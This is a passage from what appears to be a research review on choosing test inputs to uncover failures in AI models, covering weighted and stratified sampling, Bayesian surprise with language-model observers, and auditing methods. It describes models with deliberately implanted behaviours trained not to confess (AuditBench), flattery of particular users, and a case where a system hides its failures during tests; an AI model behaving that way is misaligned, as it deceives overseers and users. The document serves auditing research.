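Berrada and colleagues correct this bias with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). It multiplies each result by a weight before averaging:

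v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

N is the number of inputs in the pool, M is the number the tester will draw, m is the position of this draw, and q is the probability of drawing this input at that point. If all remaining inputs are equally likely to be drawn, every weight is 1. An input that is more likely to be drawn than that gets a weight below 1.

In the example, the failing prompt gets a weight of 2/3 if it comes first and 5/9 if it comes second:

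| Draw | Probability | Raw failure rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing prompt first | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Failing prompt second | 30% | 50% | 27.8% |
| Failing prompt not drawn | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 40% | 25% |

The weighted estimate is correct on average, and its standard deviation is 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for an estimate from two prompts chosen at random. This improvement depends on how well the score predicts failure. If one of the passing prompts had the score of 3 and the failing prompt had a score of 1, the weighted estimate would still average 25%, but its standard deviation would rise to 32 points. In the worst case, the tester would estimate a failure rate of 83%.

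### Choosing the odds for a weighted sample

The best odds of choosing an input are proportional to the loss on it, a measure of how badly the model did. Testers don't know the loss before they have a label, so Berrada and colleagues predict it with a surrogate. Their loss is the Shannon surprise of the correct label under the tested model. An input's score is the expected value of this surprise, calculated using the surrogate's probabilities for the possible labels.

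Suppose the model gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive, while the surrogate gives it only 20%. The expected surprise is 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 2.30, or 1.86 nats. For a second review that both models give a 90% chance, the expected surprise is 0.33 nats. The tester is almost six times as likely to draw the first review because the two models disagree about it.

Earlier versions of this method retrained the surrogate after each new label, which takes a lot of compute with language models. Berrada and colleagues gave a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and left it unchanged after that. Llama 2 7B worked as a surrogate for the 70B version. The median reduction in squared error was 32%, which makes a typical error about 18% smaller.

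The method failed in one case, when the surrogate and the model under test were both versions of Llama 2 70B and the task was to classify film reviews. The cause was wrong labels in the dataset. The two models agreed on the right answer for the mislabelled reviews, so the tester rarely drew them. When it did draw one, the wrong label produced a large loss, which the formula multiplied by a large weight.

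Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews whose recorded labels had a surprise of more than 5 nats for the model, and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. Removing all reviews above 3 nats solved the problem. A tester who ranks failures by surprise should therefore expect some of the top results to be annotator errors.

Testers also need to know how far to trust an estimate from a single sample. To measure this, Berrada and colleagues repeatedly resampled the weighted losses and calculated how much the average varied. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals for the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time, so the intervals are useful but slightly overconfident.

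### Dividing the tests among groups

When LURE did no better than random sampling on free-text answers, Liu and colleagues first suspected the uncertainty score, which was high for answers that could be worded in many ways, even if all the wordings meant the same thing. But replacing it with a score based on meaning didn't help. They concluded that the weights caused the problem, because a surrogate is often confident about questions that are difficult for the model under test. A failure on such a question then gets a very large weight, as in the example with the misleading score.

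Their alternative is to divide the pool into groups and draw questions at random within each, so that one badly scored question can't get an extreme weight of its own. They use an approximate form of Neyman allocation to decide how many questions to draw from each group. Exact Neyman allocation makes that number proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results.

Suppose a pool has 9,000 easy questions with a failure rate of 1% and 1,000 hard ones with a failure rate of 50%. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so Neyman allocation would assign 64 of every 100 tests to the easy group and 36 to the hard one. The table compares this with other ways of using 100 tests:

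| Method | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected failures | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 90 | about 10 | 6 | 2.4 points |
| Groups in proportion to size | 90 | 10 | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Neyman allocation | 64 | 36 | 19 | 1.4 points |
| Hard questions only | 0 | 100 | 50 | no valid estimate |

A tester finds the most failures by spending the whole budget on the hard questions. Neyman allocation finds fewer than half as many, but it gives the most precise estimate for the whole pool. It assigns most of the tests to the easy group because that group is so large that a small error in its failure rate has a big effect on the overall estimate.

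In practice, the tester doesn't know the standard deviations. Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. They put the questions whose ten answers all agreed in one group and divided the rest into four groups by the entropy of their answers. They then estimated the standard deviation for each group of questions from how often the smaller model gave its most common answer.

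They also added 0.75 to each of these estimates, which can't exceed 0.5 on their own, so no group gets more than 5/3 times as many tests per question as any other, apart from rounding. In the example above, this would give about 86 easy questions and 14 hard ones. Adding the constant limits both the benefit of a good surrogate and the damage from a bad one.

The method achieved moderate gains on four benchmarks, with models that included GPT-5.4. With 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, it needed 144 labels instead of 200.

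All these benchmarks have answers that a program can extract and check. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended responses to future research because grading errors could hide any improvement in the sampling. The method also requires a cheaper model for which roughly the same questions are difficult.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

Expected information gain is an average over the hypotheses the tester already has in mind. If none of them is right, the tester may learn very little from the test with the highest expected gain. Chari and Pattanaik (2026) demonstrated this in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* with a game in which a learner has to discover a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 100. The learner picks a number and finds out whether it fits the rule.

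The hypotheses were short programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. After each answer, the learner discarded the programs that it contradicted, and asked for new ones when too few were left. Chari and Pattanaik compared three ways of picking the next number. One maximised expected information gain, one picked a number that should fit the learner's current best guess, and one picked at random. The table shows how many numbers the learner needed for some of the rules, up to a limit of 50:

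| Rule | Random | Expected to fit | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | not found | 8 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Digits add up to less than 8 | not found | not found | 43 |
| One less than a prime | not found | not found | not found |

Maximising information gain worked best for most of the complicated rules but was slowest for all four easy ones. The researchers say it was slow on the easy rules because the most informative numbers eliminated many hypotheses at once, and Gemini then often replaced those hypotheses with invalid or overly specific programs. They call this a support-mismatch trap, where the support is the set of hypotheses the language model is reasonably likely to propose.

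The published record for the rule "multiples of 4" shows how this can happen. The learner started with the right rule as its best guess, then tried 64 and 32. Both fit, but both are also powers of 2, and the learner became practically certain that the rule was "powers of 2". It next tried 22 and 77, which fit neither rule and so couldn't reveal the mistake. The fifth number, 36, did. Under the paper's stated rule of stopping at 95% confidence in one hypothesis, the learner should have stopped after two numbers, with the wrong answer.

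Chari and Pattanaik suggest that picking numbers expected to fit the rule, often criticised as confirmation bias, can be a sensible way to avoid the trap. Their results support this only weakly, because random choice did at least as well on all the easy rules. They also give only one count for each rule and method, and don't show how much the counts vary between runs.

The same problem can affect a tester who assumes that failure rates never change. If category B keeps passing until the tester's belief is Beta(1,9999), the expected information gain of another test is 0.00004 nats. The tester would have almost no reason to test B again, and might never discover that an update had broken it. Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change before the test raises the expected gain to about 0.0035 nats, roughly 80 times as much. That is nearly the same as the gain when the tester's belief was Beta(1,99),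 so B would again be worth an occasional test.

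## Language models as the observer whose beliefs change

A language model can serve as the observer because it can propose a hypothesis in words and judge how plausible it is before and after seeing evidence. The hypothesis can cut across the tester's categories, such as "the model gives worse advice when the user sounds tired". A tester who keeps only one failure rate per category can't represent that hypothesis, and would add a category for tired users only if they already suspected a problem.

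Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a system that searches scientific datasets for surprising patterns, using changes in a language model's beliefs to measure surprise. None of their experiments concern the behaviour of AI models, but their method of measuring a language model's beliefs could be applied to hypotheses about anything, including another model.

### Turning sampled answers into a belief

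AutoDiscovery starts with a dataset and no research question. It then repeats these steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis that predicts the result.
2. The model answers many times whether the hypothesis is true or false, without seeing the result. In the main experiments, GPT-4o answered 30 times.
3. Further copies of the model write the analysis code, fix its errors and summarise what it found.
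4. The model answers the same question the same number of times again, now with the result in its prompt.
5. A program turns both sets of answers into beta distributions and measures how far the belief moved.

As an illustration, Agarwal and colleagues use a dataset of hurricanes and the hypothesis that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts the property damage. Suppose the model answers "true" 3 times out of 10 before seeing the result and 9 times out of 10 afterwards. The paper's formula starts from a flat Beta(1,1) and keeps the earlier answers in the later belief:

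- Before the result, the belief is Beta(1 + 3, 1 + 7) = Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33.
- After the result, it is Beta(1 + 3 + 9, 1 + 7 + 1) = Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59.

The Bayesian surprise is 1.80 nats.

The system counts this as a surprise only because the mean crossed one half, though moving to or from exactly one half also counts. If 6 of the 10 later answers had been "true", the mean would have risen only to 0.45 and the score would have been zero, even though most of the later answers favoured the hypothesis. A rise from 6 "true" answers to 10 would also score zero, despite a Bayesian surprise of 1.14 nats, because the model already leaned towards the hypothesis.

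In the 2025 version, the search receives a reward of 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise, so the size of the Bayesian surprise does not affect where the search goes next. A revision in February 2026 replaced this binary reward with a graded one based on the change in the mean.

### Searching a tree of hypotheses

The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Below each one are follow-up hypotheses, which the model proposes after reading the earlier experiments on that branch. To decide which branch to extend, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each branch gets this score:

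share of surprises in the branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely visited. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with 6 surprises in 12 visits scores 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21, and a branch with 1 surprise in 3 visits scores 0.33 + 1.41 = 1.75 (rounded). The search extends the second branch, because three visits are too few to rule it out. If C were 0, it would extend the first branch.

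Another rule limits how many follow-ups each hypothesis can have and raises that limit as the search visits the hypothesis more often. The search therefore divides its budget between new ideas and follow-ups to old ones.

### Results on 21 scientific datasets

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with up to 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four simpler searches that used the same model and definition of surprise. One proposed every hypothesis independently, one followed a single chain, one always extended the most successful branch, and one kept the best eight hypotheses at each level of the tree.

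AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than these alternatives and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, AutoDiscovery did no better than a search that always extends the most successful branch. They suspect that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, which would leave less for a more sophisticated search to improve.

These counts show only what surprised the model that was guiding the search. To find out whether people would be surprised too, the researchers had three raters judge each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The hypotheses came from searches with four different rewards:

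| What the search rewarded | Surprising to raters | Interesting to raters | Useful to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model's own rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model's own rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model's own rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Changes in the model's answers predicted human surprise far better than the model's own reports of whether it was surprised. But the raters found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever reward the search had used, so surprise did not make a finding more valuable to them.

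The paper describes the raters as domain experts, which overstates their expertise. They were recruited online, had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. In the published questionnaire, they rated how strongly they believed a hypothesis, not whether the result surprised them, so the researchers presumably inferred surprise by comparing the raters' beliefs with the results. The overall score of 0.67 is higher than the scores for raters with low (0.64), medium (0.66) and high (0.62) familiarity with the data, so it cannot be a plain average of the three.

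More of the surprises were shifts from "true" to "false" than from "false" to "true". Some of the shifts to "false" may reflect a lack of data rather than a mistaken initial belief, because a real effect can fail to show up in a small dataset. Someone testing an AI model would face the same problem if they ran too few prompts.

### Paying twice for the same discovery

AutoDiscovery asks for the model's initial belief about each hypothesis without taking earlier experiments into account. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) point out that this can reward the same discovery repeatedly.

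Suppose a system of this kind has found that tired-sounding users get worse advice. It then tests whether users who mention a sleepless night also get worse advice, and the observer's belief rises from 0.20 to 0.90. If initial beliefs are fixed, this counts as a second big surprise. An observer who took the first finding into account might have started at 0.75. The belief would then rise by only 0.15, less than the 0.3 that the follow-up study requires for a surprise.

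The researchers asked experts in neuroscience and social science to look at hypotheses alongside the five most similar earlier ones and their results. The experts judged that earlier findings substantially implied 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses and 8 of the 32 social science hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had classed as surprising. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part, and the appendix for the study's details contains only "TBA".

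To update the initial beliefs, the researchers put the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results into the prompt. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, this reduced the average number of surprises from 85.1 to 53.3. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier evidence moved some beliefs the wrong way, which created new surprises equal to 16% of the original number. Including every earlier result worked slightly less well and, in longer runs, used over eight times as much text.

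Rewarding the search with the updated measure made no difference to the number of surprises it found. The researchers therefore changed how the search picks its next hypothesis from the candidates:

- It discards a candidate if showing the model earlier results shifts its belief by more than 0.2, since those results probably already imply the answer.
- Among the rest, it picks the candidate least similar to the hypotheses already tested.
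- It removes near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

Together with updated beliefs, these changes raised the accumulated surprise by 30.62% on average, or about 41 extra surprises in 500 experiments. Adding only duplicate removal to the original search produced about half of that gain. The same model and updating method filtered the candidates and counted the surprises, and no human judged the final list, so it is unclear whether people would also find these results more surprising.

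### Automated Capability Discovery

A separate line of research does use one language model to investigate another, but without measuring beliefs. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the investigating model the scientist and the system under test the subject:

1. The scientist reads a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
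2. It writes a new type of task as a computer program, with instructions and a scoring rule. For open-ended tasks, another language model acts as judge.
3. It checks how easily the subject solves a draft and adjusts the difficulty.
4. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently, and a failure mode if it fails consistently.

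With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o failed some very simple tasks. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but left "Dog" in place. However, it solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues.

The choice of scientist had a large effect on the tasks generated. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

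Human raters judged 92.2% of the tasks that GPT-4o wrote for itself to be clear and valid. The automated scoring had an F1 of 0.86 against human verdicts, where F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted. This number is hard to interpret alone, because accepting every answer would also give 0.86 if three quarters of them were right. The automated scoring was slightly too lenient, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks.

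One paper presents GPT-4o's answer to a task as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but this seems to be a mistake. The task is to describe an object from three views. The front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, which makes 7, but the side view is 5 units high. Taken literally, these two views can't show the same object.

The scientist also writes a report that highlights surprising successes and failures. It chooses these after seeing the results, with no record of what it expected beforehand. AutoDiscovery's comparison suggests that such after-the-fact ratings can differ greatly from human surprise. Lu and colleagues also found that people still picked better examples.

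### What a version for testing models would need

A belief-based tester could combine the two systems. It would propose hypotheses about the subject's behaviour, have an observer rate how plausible they are, run experiments on the subject, and then have the observer rate the hypotheses again.

The experiments would need more care than AutoDiscovery's, because the system would have to create its own data. To test the hypothesis about tired users, it could write 100 requests for advice in both a neutral and a tired version, run each several times, and have a judge grade the answers without seeing the requests. Even then, if the subject gives tired users shorter answers and the judge prefers long ones, the hypothesis will look true whether or not the advice is worse.

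The system would also need to update its beliefs between experiments so that it didn't keep rediscovering the problem with tired users. It would need a separate measure of harm, since Bayesian surprise doesn't include one. The main test would be whether it finds more distinct failure modes, confirmed by people, than a search for novel tasks does on the same budget.

There appears to be no published system that looks for failures in AI models in this way. Three recent ones have some of the parts:

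- *ProbeLLM* chooses each test in light of earlier results, but its aim is to collect many distinct failure modes with enough examples of each, not to change an observer's beliefs.
- SURF, from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), takes a description of a failure in ordinary language and searches for prompts that trigger it. It could test a hypothesis about tired users, but somebody has to supply the description.
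- *RvB* (2026) describes an attacking system that updates a belief about its defender. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected payoff, not the most informative one. The paper also treats the changing state of the defended system as a stand-in for the belief, so nothing measures how far it moved.

### Whether sampled answers are beliefs

Using a language model as the observer assumes that its answers reveal something like a belief. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) recommends interpreting the probabilities that models give to answers more modestly, as learned statistical associations. A tester can accept that interpretation and still use sampled answers if the answers behave enough like beliefs for the surprise calculation to make sense.

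A model's measured beliefs should not depend on wording. If a model answers "true" 7 times out of 10 to "tired users get worse advice" and 5 times out of 10 to "tired users do not get worse advice", the two implied probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. AutoDiscovery uses one wording for each hypothesis, so it can't detect this inconsistency. Asking about several paraphrases and the opposite claim would reveal it.

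The measured beliefs also depend on the permitted answers. The February 2026 revision replaced "true" and "false" with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because the researchers found that two options exaggerated moderate beliefs. Their sampling temperature of 0.7 may have contributed, since temperatures below 1 make likely answers even likelier. A model that would answer "true" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 83% of the time at 0.7.

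The revision also lets the model decline to answer, which separates ignorance from conflicting evidence. Ten answers of "uncertain" give Beta(6,6), a fairly firm belief that the evidence is balanced. If the model declines eight times and answers "uncertain" twice, the result is Beta(2,2), which is much vaguer.

A model's beliefs can also appear to change by chance. Suppose a model is evenly divided on a hypothesis and the experiment has no effect on its answers. With 30 answers before and 30 after, the mean still has about a 35% chance of crossing or touching one half, which counts as a surprise under the 2025 rule. If the model answers "true" 30% of the time, the chance is only about 2%. The original search could therefore earn rewards by proposing hypotheses on which the model was undecided. Requiring a shift of at least 0.3, as the follow-up does, makes such false surprises much rarer.

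### Deference to the evidence

An observer should weigh new evidence against what it already knew. In the notes to the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues describe testing GPT-4o on the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. With 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts in the prompt, the model's belief in the hypothesis fell from 0.96 to 0.51, as if the model had no prior knowledge of the subject.

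AutoDiscovery's formula, which adds the earlier answers back in, gives 0.74, and the researchers present this as a reason to use it. But the result is about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51 only because the formula gives both sets of answers equal weight. If the facts on the two sides are equally strong, they cancel out, and by Bayes' theorem the belief should stay at 0.96 rather than fall to 0.74 or 0.51.

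The formula also treats each answer as a new observation, although all the answers come from one model given the same text. In the hurricane example, asking 100 times instead of 10 and getting the same proportions would raise the Bayesian surprise from 1.80 to 18.3 nats without any new evidence. The revised version largely avoids this by using the change in the mean.

Language models can also make the opposite mistake and keep a belief despite contrary evidence. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined failed attempts by an AI agent to discover hidden scientific laws. In about a quarter of the failures they categorised, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise its belief. The difference may arise because the agent was defending its own hypothesis over a long investigation,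 whereas GPT-4o was judging a list of facts in a single prompt. A tester therefore can't assume that the second round of answers reflects the strength of the evidence.

A safer method is to take only the initial belief from the language model and calculate the rest. Suppose the observer gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis that tired-sounding requests double the rate of bad advice from 10% to 20%, and 70% to no effect. The tester sends 100 tired-sounding requests, and 18 get bad advice. That result is about 17 times as probable under the hypothesis as under no effect, so Bayes' theorem raises the 30% to 88%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.73 nats. The drawback is that somebody has to turn the hypothesis into exact failure rates.

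*BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps an explicit belief state built from experimental results. The method helped a language model find good solutions in fewer trials, but the researchers tested it only on numerical optimisation problems.

### Blind spots shared with the system under test

Calculating the update doesn't help if the observer and the subject make the same mistakes. Suppose both models learned from similar text that a certain drug is safe for children when it isn't. When the subject recommends the drug, the observer's belief hardly changes because it had predicted that answer. If a related model grades the answer, it will probably mark the answer as correct. The risk is greatest when one model fills every role, as GPT-4o did in Lu and colleagues' main experiment.

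The reverse problem arises when the observer's knowledge is out of date and it is surprised by something people already know. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to investigate a version of Llama 3 8B released in July 2024. They describe the failures it found as new discoveries for the scientist model, although people already knew that smaller models fail in these ways. An observer can also be surprised by a newer model's abilities simply because it learned about older models.

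Using models from several companies as observers would reduce these problems, but models trained on much the same public text may still make the same errors. Human experts can check some of the hypotheses that did not score as surprising for any model, including a random sample of those on which all the observers agreed.

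## What each measure assumes, and cases in which they disagree

An observer who makes the same mistakes as the system under test won't find them surprising. The other measures also miss some unusual behaviour, depending on what the tester compares the system with and the assumptions behind that comparison.

| Measure | Reference | Access needed | What must be true of the system under test | Is there a score before the run? | What breaks it |
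|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data distance | Activation traces of the training data | Internal activations, and the training data or a fair sample of it | It fails more often on unfamiliar inputs, and distances between its traces are meaningful | No, but there is one before anyone labels the output | Mistakes learned from the training data, or a badly chosen layer |
| Distance from passing inputs | Inputs the model has handled correctly | Hidden states (its own or a similar model's) and some labels | Inputs close to a success usually succeed | Yes, before the model writes an answer | Failures right beside successes, or successes nobody has labelled yet |
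| Novelty | Tests already run | The text of the inputs | Failures cluster, and differences in text match differences in behaviour | Yes | Irrelevant differences in wording, or a changed answer to an old prompt |
| Deviation from a prediction | The observer's prediction | Responses, and an observer able to predict them | It is regular enough to predict, and its unexpected responses are more often wrong | No, only the average surprise to expect | Harmless randomness, or an observer who expects the failure |
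| Bayesian surprise | The observer's beliefs before the result | Results, and a prior over a list of hypotheses | At least one hypothesis describes it roughly | No, only the expected information gain | A list that leaves out the truth, or big updates about harmless matters |

Measuring distance from the training data is practically infeasible for large language models, according to COINSE's *Clotho is accepted to FSE 2026* (2025), a note from the group behind *Clotho*. The first row therefore applies mainly to classifiers and to models with a small, known set of fine-tuning data.

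### Seven cases

The next table shows how the measures respond to seven constructed cases, assuming the tester has the access each measure requires. Shannon surprise represents deviation from a prediction.

| Case | Training-data distance | Distance from passing inputs | Novelty | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar-looking prompt triggers an implanted behaviour | Usually low | Usually low | Low | High | High if the tester thought failures were rare |
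| The model answers a prompt in a rare language normally | High | High | High | Low | Depends on the tester's categories |
| The answers to a familiar prompt vary at random | Low | Low | Low | Stays high | Fades |
| A silent update changes the answer to an old prompt | Low | Low | Zero | High | High if the tester allowed for a change |
| A behaviour is missing from the observer's hypotheses | Low | Low | Low | High only if the observer predicts whole responses | Low |
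| The system hides its failures during tests | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| The prompt is nonsense | High | High | High | Depends on the prediction | Depends on the tester's categories |

The first three scores depend on the input, and the first two also depend on how the model processes it. They are high in only two cases, one where the model answers correctly and one where no user would ever send the prompt. These cases are designed to separate the measures, so they don't show how often distance fails in practice. *Clotho*'s rankings, for instance, found many real failures.

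### An implanted behaviour

Researchers sometimes train a fault into a model on purpose, so that they know what an auditor should find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. They implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

One of the behaviours is giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, while treating everyone else normally. A message such as "I work at Anthropic. Is this experiment well designed?" looks like any other request for feedback, so its novelty is low. It is also probably close to passing inputs, because the model answers the same question honestly when people at other companies ask it.

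How far the trigger for an implanted behaviour is from the training data depends on which data the tester uses for comparison. If that data includes the conversations that implanted the behaviour, the trigger will look familiar. If it includes only data from before the behaviour was implanted, the trigger might stand out, but a tester who knew which conversations to leave out would already know about the implanted behaviour.

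Scoring the answer reveals more than scoring the input. If the experiment has an obvious flaw and the tester gave unqualified praise a probability of 0.05, the praise scores 3.0 nats. But the tester has to run the prompt first, and none of the three input scores would lead the tester to choose it. A tester who suspected that the employer mattered could expose the behaviour quickly by sending the same plan under two employers' names.

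Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools by giving them to an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator questioned each target model and named 10 possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

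None of the 13 set-ups in the comparison used any of the five measures to choose inputs. The closest one used Petri, an auditing program that turned 106 written instructions into conversations with the target model. The investigator received the 50 conversations with the highest combined scores for being concerning and bizarre. Its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it became much better at detecting models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17).

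This is weak evidence about whether bizarreness is a useful guide. The standard instructions were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, which few of the implanted behaviours involve, and there was no comparison with 50 randomly chosen conversations. Investigators who read Petri's summaries also questioned the target only about a third as often.

Another tool used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula behind Bayesian surprise, to compare a model's next-token prediction at an intermediate layer with its final prediction. It kept the places where the two differed most. This helped little on any type of model. But the tool measures how a prediction changes inside the model, whereas Bayesian surprise measures how an observer's beliefs change.

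*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering the activations of AuditBench models towards honesty raised the success rate on two groups of the models from 42% to 44% without steering to between 83% and 91%. This method doesn't rank inputs by surprise either, and there appears to be no published test of a surprise measure for choosing inputs on AuditBench.

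Such a test would be fairly easy to set up. A researcher could build a pool of 1,000 prompts in which only three come from people at Anthropic, then check how early one of them appears in each score's ranking. Running 100 prompts at random would have a 27% chance of including at least one, so a useful score would have to do better.

The results would still need careful interpretation, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that the original model already had. A surprise score could therefore lead testers to a real fault that would not be counted as a success. Faults added by narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to detect than those that arise in ordinary training.

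*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) measures surprise against a known truth, but for training datasets instead of test inputs. A language model reads a dataset and predicts up to four behaviours that training on it would cause. The surprise score is 1 minus the quality of the best match between these predictions and the real effect, so a partial match scores 0.5 and a complete miss scores 1. The score measures deviation from a prediction, but calculating it requires already knowing the behaviour, so it is unsuitable for finding unknown ones.

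### A rare language, answered normally

The shop's first Welsh refund request was novel, but its acceptance had a Shannon surprise of only 0.05 nats. Its Bayesian surprise depends on how the tester groups requests. If the tester gives Welsh requests their own category with a flat prior, the acceptance scores 0.193 nats. If the tester started with one flat prior for all refund requests and has already seen 40 acceptances in English, it scores 0.0003 nats. In the second case, the tester learns almost nothing from the result because they have assumed that language makes no difference.

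Running the Welsh request is still reasonable, because the tester didn't know for certain that it would pass. Once it has passed, the next Welsh request will score lower for novelty and for distance from passing inputs. Its distance from the training data won't change, however many such requests the model answers correctly, so a tester who ranks inputs only by that distance could use every test on Welsh requests.

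An ordinary input can also produce an unusual response. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in open models. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about whether to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat. The question is a standard ethics exercise, so a tester would need to look at the response to notice anything unusual.

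### Answers that vary at random

Random variation in a model's wording is uninformative, but if the model varies randomly between good and bad answers, running a prompt once may miss the failure. A novelty measure gives no reason to run the prompt again, because a repeat always scores zero.

Broadwater and Broadwater measured how much a tester can miss this way. Qwen 2.5 7B passed 4,923 of their safety prompts five times each, but then failed 790 of these (16.0%) at least once in 150 further runs. Gemma 3n E4B, another small open model, later failed 214 of 5,610 such prompts (3.8%).

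A tester with a separate beta belief about each prompt could not choose among the 4,923 prompts, because they all have the same record of five passes. Broadwater and Broadwater instead ranked them by how similar in meaning they were to prompts that had already failed. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.7 times as many for Gemma. A trained classifier did slightly better, at 2.5 and 1.9 times.

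So similarity to known failures was useful here, whereas a pure novelty score would steer the tester away from those prompts. Some of the clustering could come from the automated judge, though. If the judge tends to misread answers on a particular subject, its false alarms will also cluster among similar prompts.

### A silent update

Suppose the shop's supplier replaces the model without notice, and the new version always refuses 2% of the requests that the old one accepted. The old requests are not novel, and they are in the reference set of passing inputs, so a tester who follows either score will test other inputs instead.

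The tester has to repeat old tests to notice the change. If the tester repeats 100 old requests chosen at random, there is about an 87% chance that the model now refuses at least one of them. That refusal will have a high Shannon surprise, and also a high Bayesian surprise if the tester allowed in advance for a change.

A tester with access to activations could detect the update with a single prompt. The same model should produce nearly the same trace for that prompt each time, so a clearly different trace means the model has changed. This wouldn't show whether its answers had become worse. The tester would also have to rebuild the reference set, because distances between traces from two different models may be meaningless. An update is most likely to be unannounced when the tester can reach the model only through the supplier's interface, which usually hides the activations.

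### Behaviour outside the observer's hypotheses

Suppose the shop's model begins advising customers to throw away their receipts. The tester checks only whether it applies the 30-day rule, so every answer passes and neither Shannon nor Bayesian surprise rises. This is misspecification, meaning that the observer's hypotheses leave out how the system really behaves. The number-guessing experiments showed that such an observer can even become more confident in a wrong hypothesis.

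An observer who predicts the whole response could notice the advice about receipts, but only among many harmless sentences that also score high.

A broad hypothesis can help. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors knew they were looking for a biased preference, but not what it was for (owls, a soft drink or something else). They had to name the specific preference to succeed. A tester who doesn't know even the general kind of behaviour needs another source of ideas.

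Users can be that source. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method that OpenAI applied to past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it:

1. Language models acting as judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. They consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change, and quote the evidence.
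3. Language models group the problems into common themes.

One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help. A tester might never think to check for this repetition, because a single offer is harmless.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so we can't tell what share of violations this signal would find. If moods worsened in 10% of conversations, for example, those would include about 18% of all conversations with violations. The signal would be useful for finding examples, but most violations would be in other conversations.

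The method is likely to miss faults that users enjoy. Two of AuditBench's implanted behaviours are flattering users and encouraging them to become emotionally attached, which would not necessarily upset anyone. A user's mood can also worsen when the model is not at fault, such as when it correctly reports bad news, so the second step is to look for a cause.

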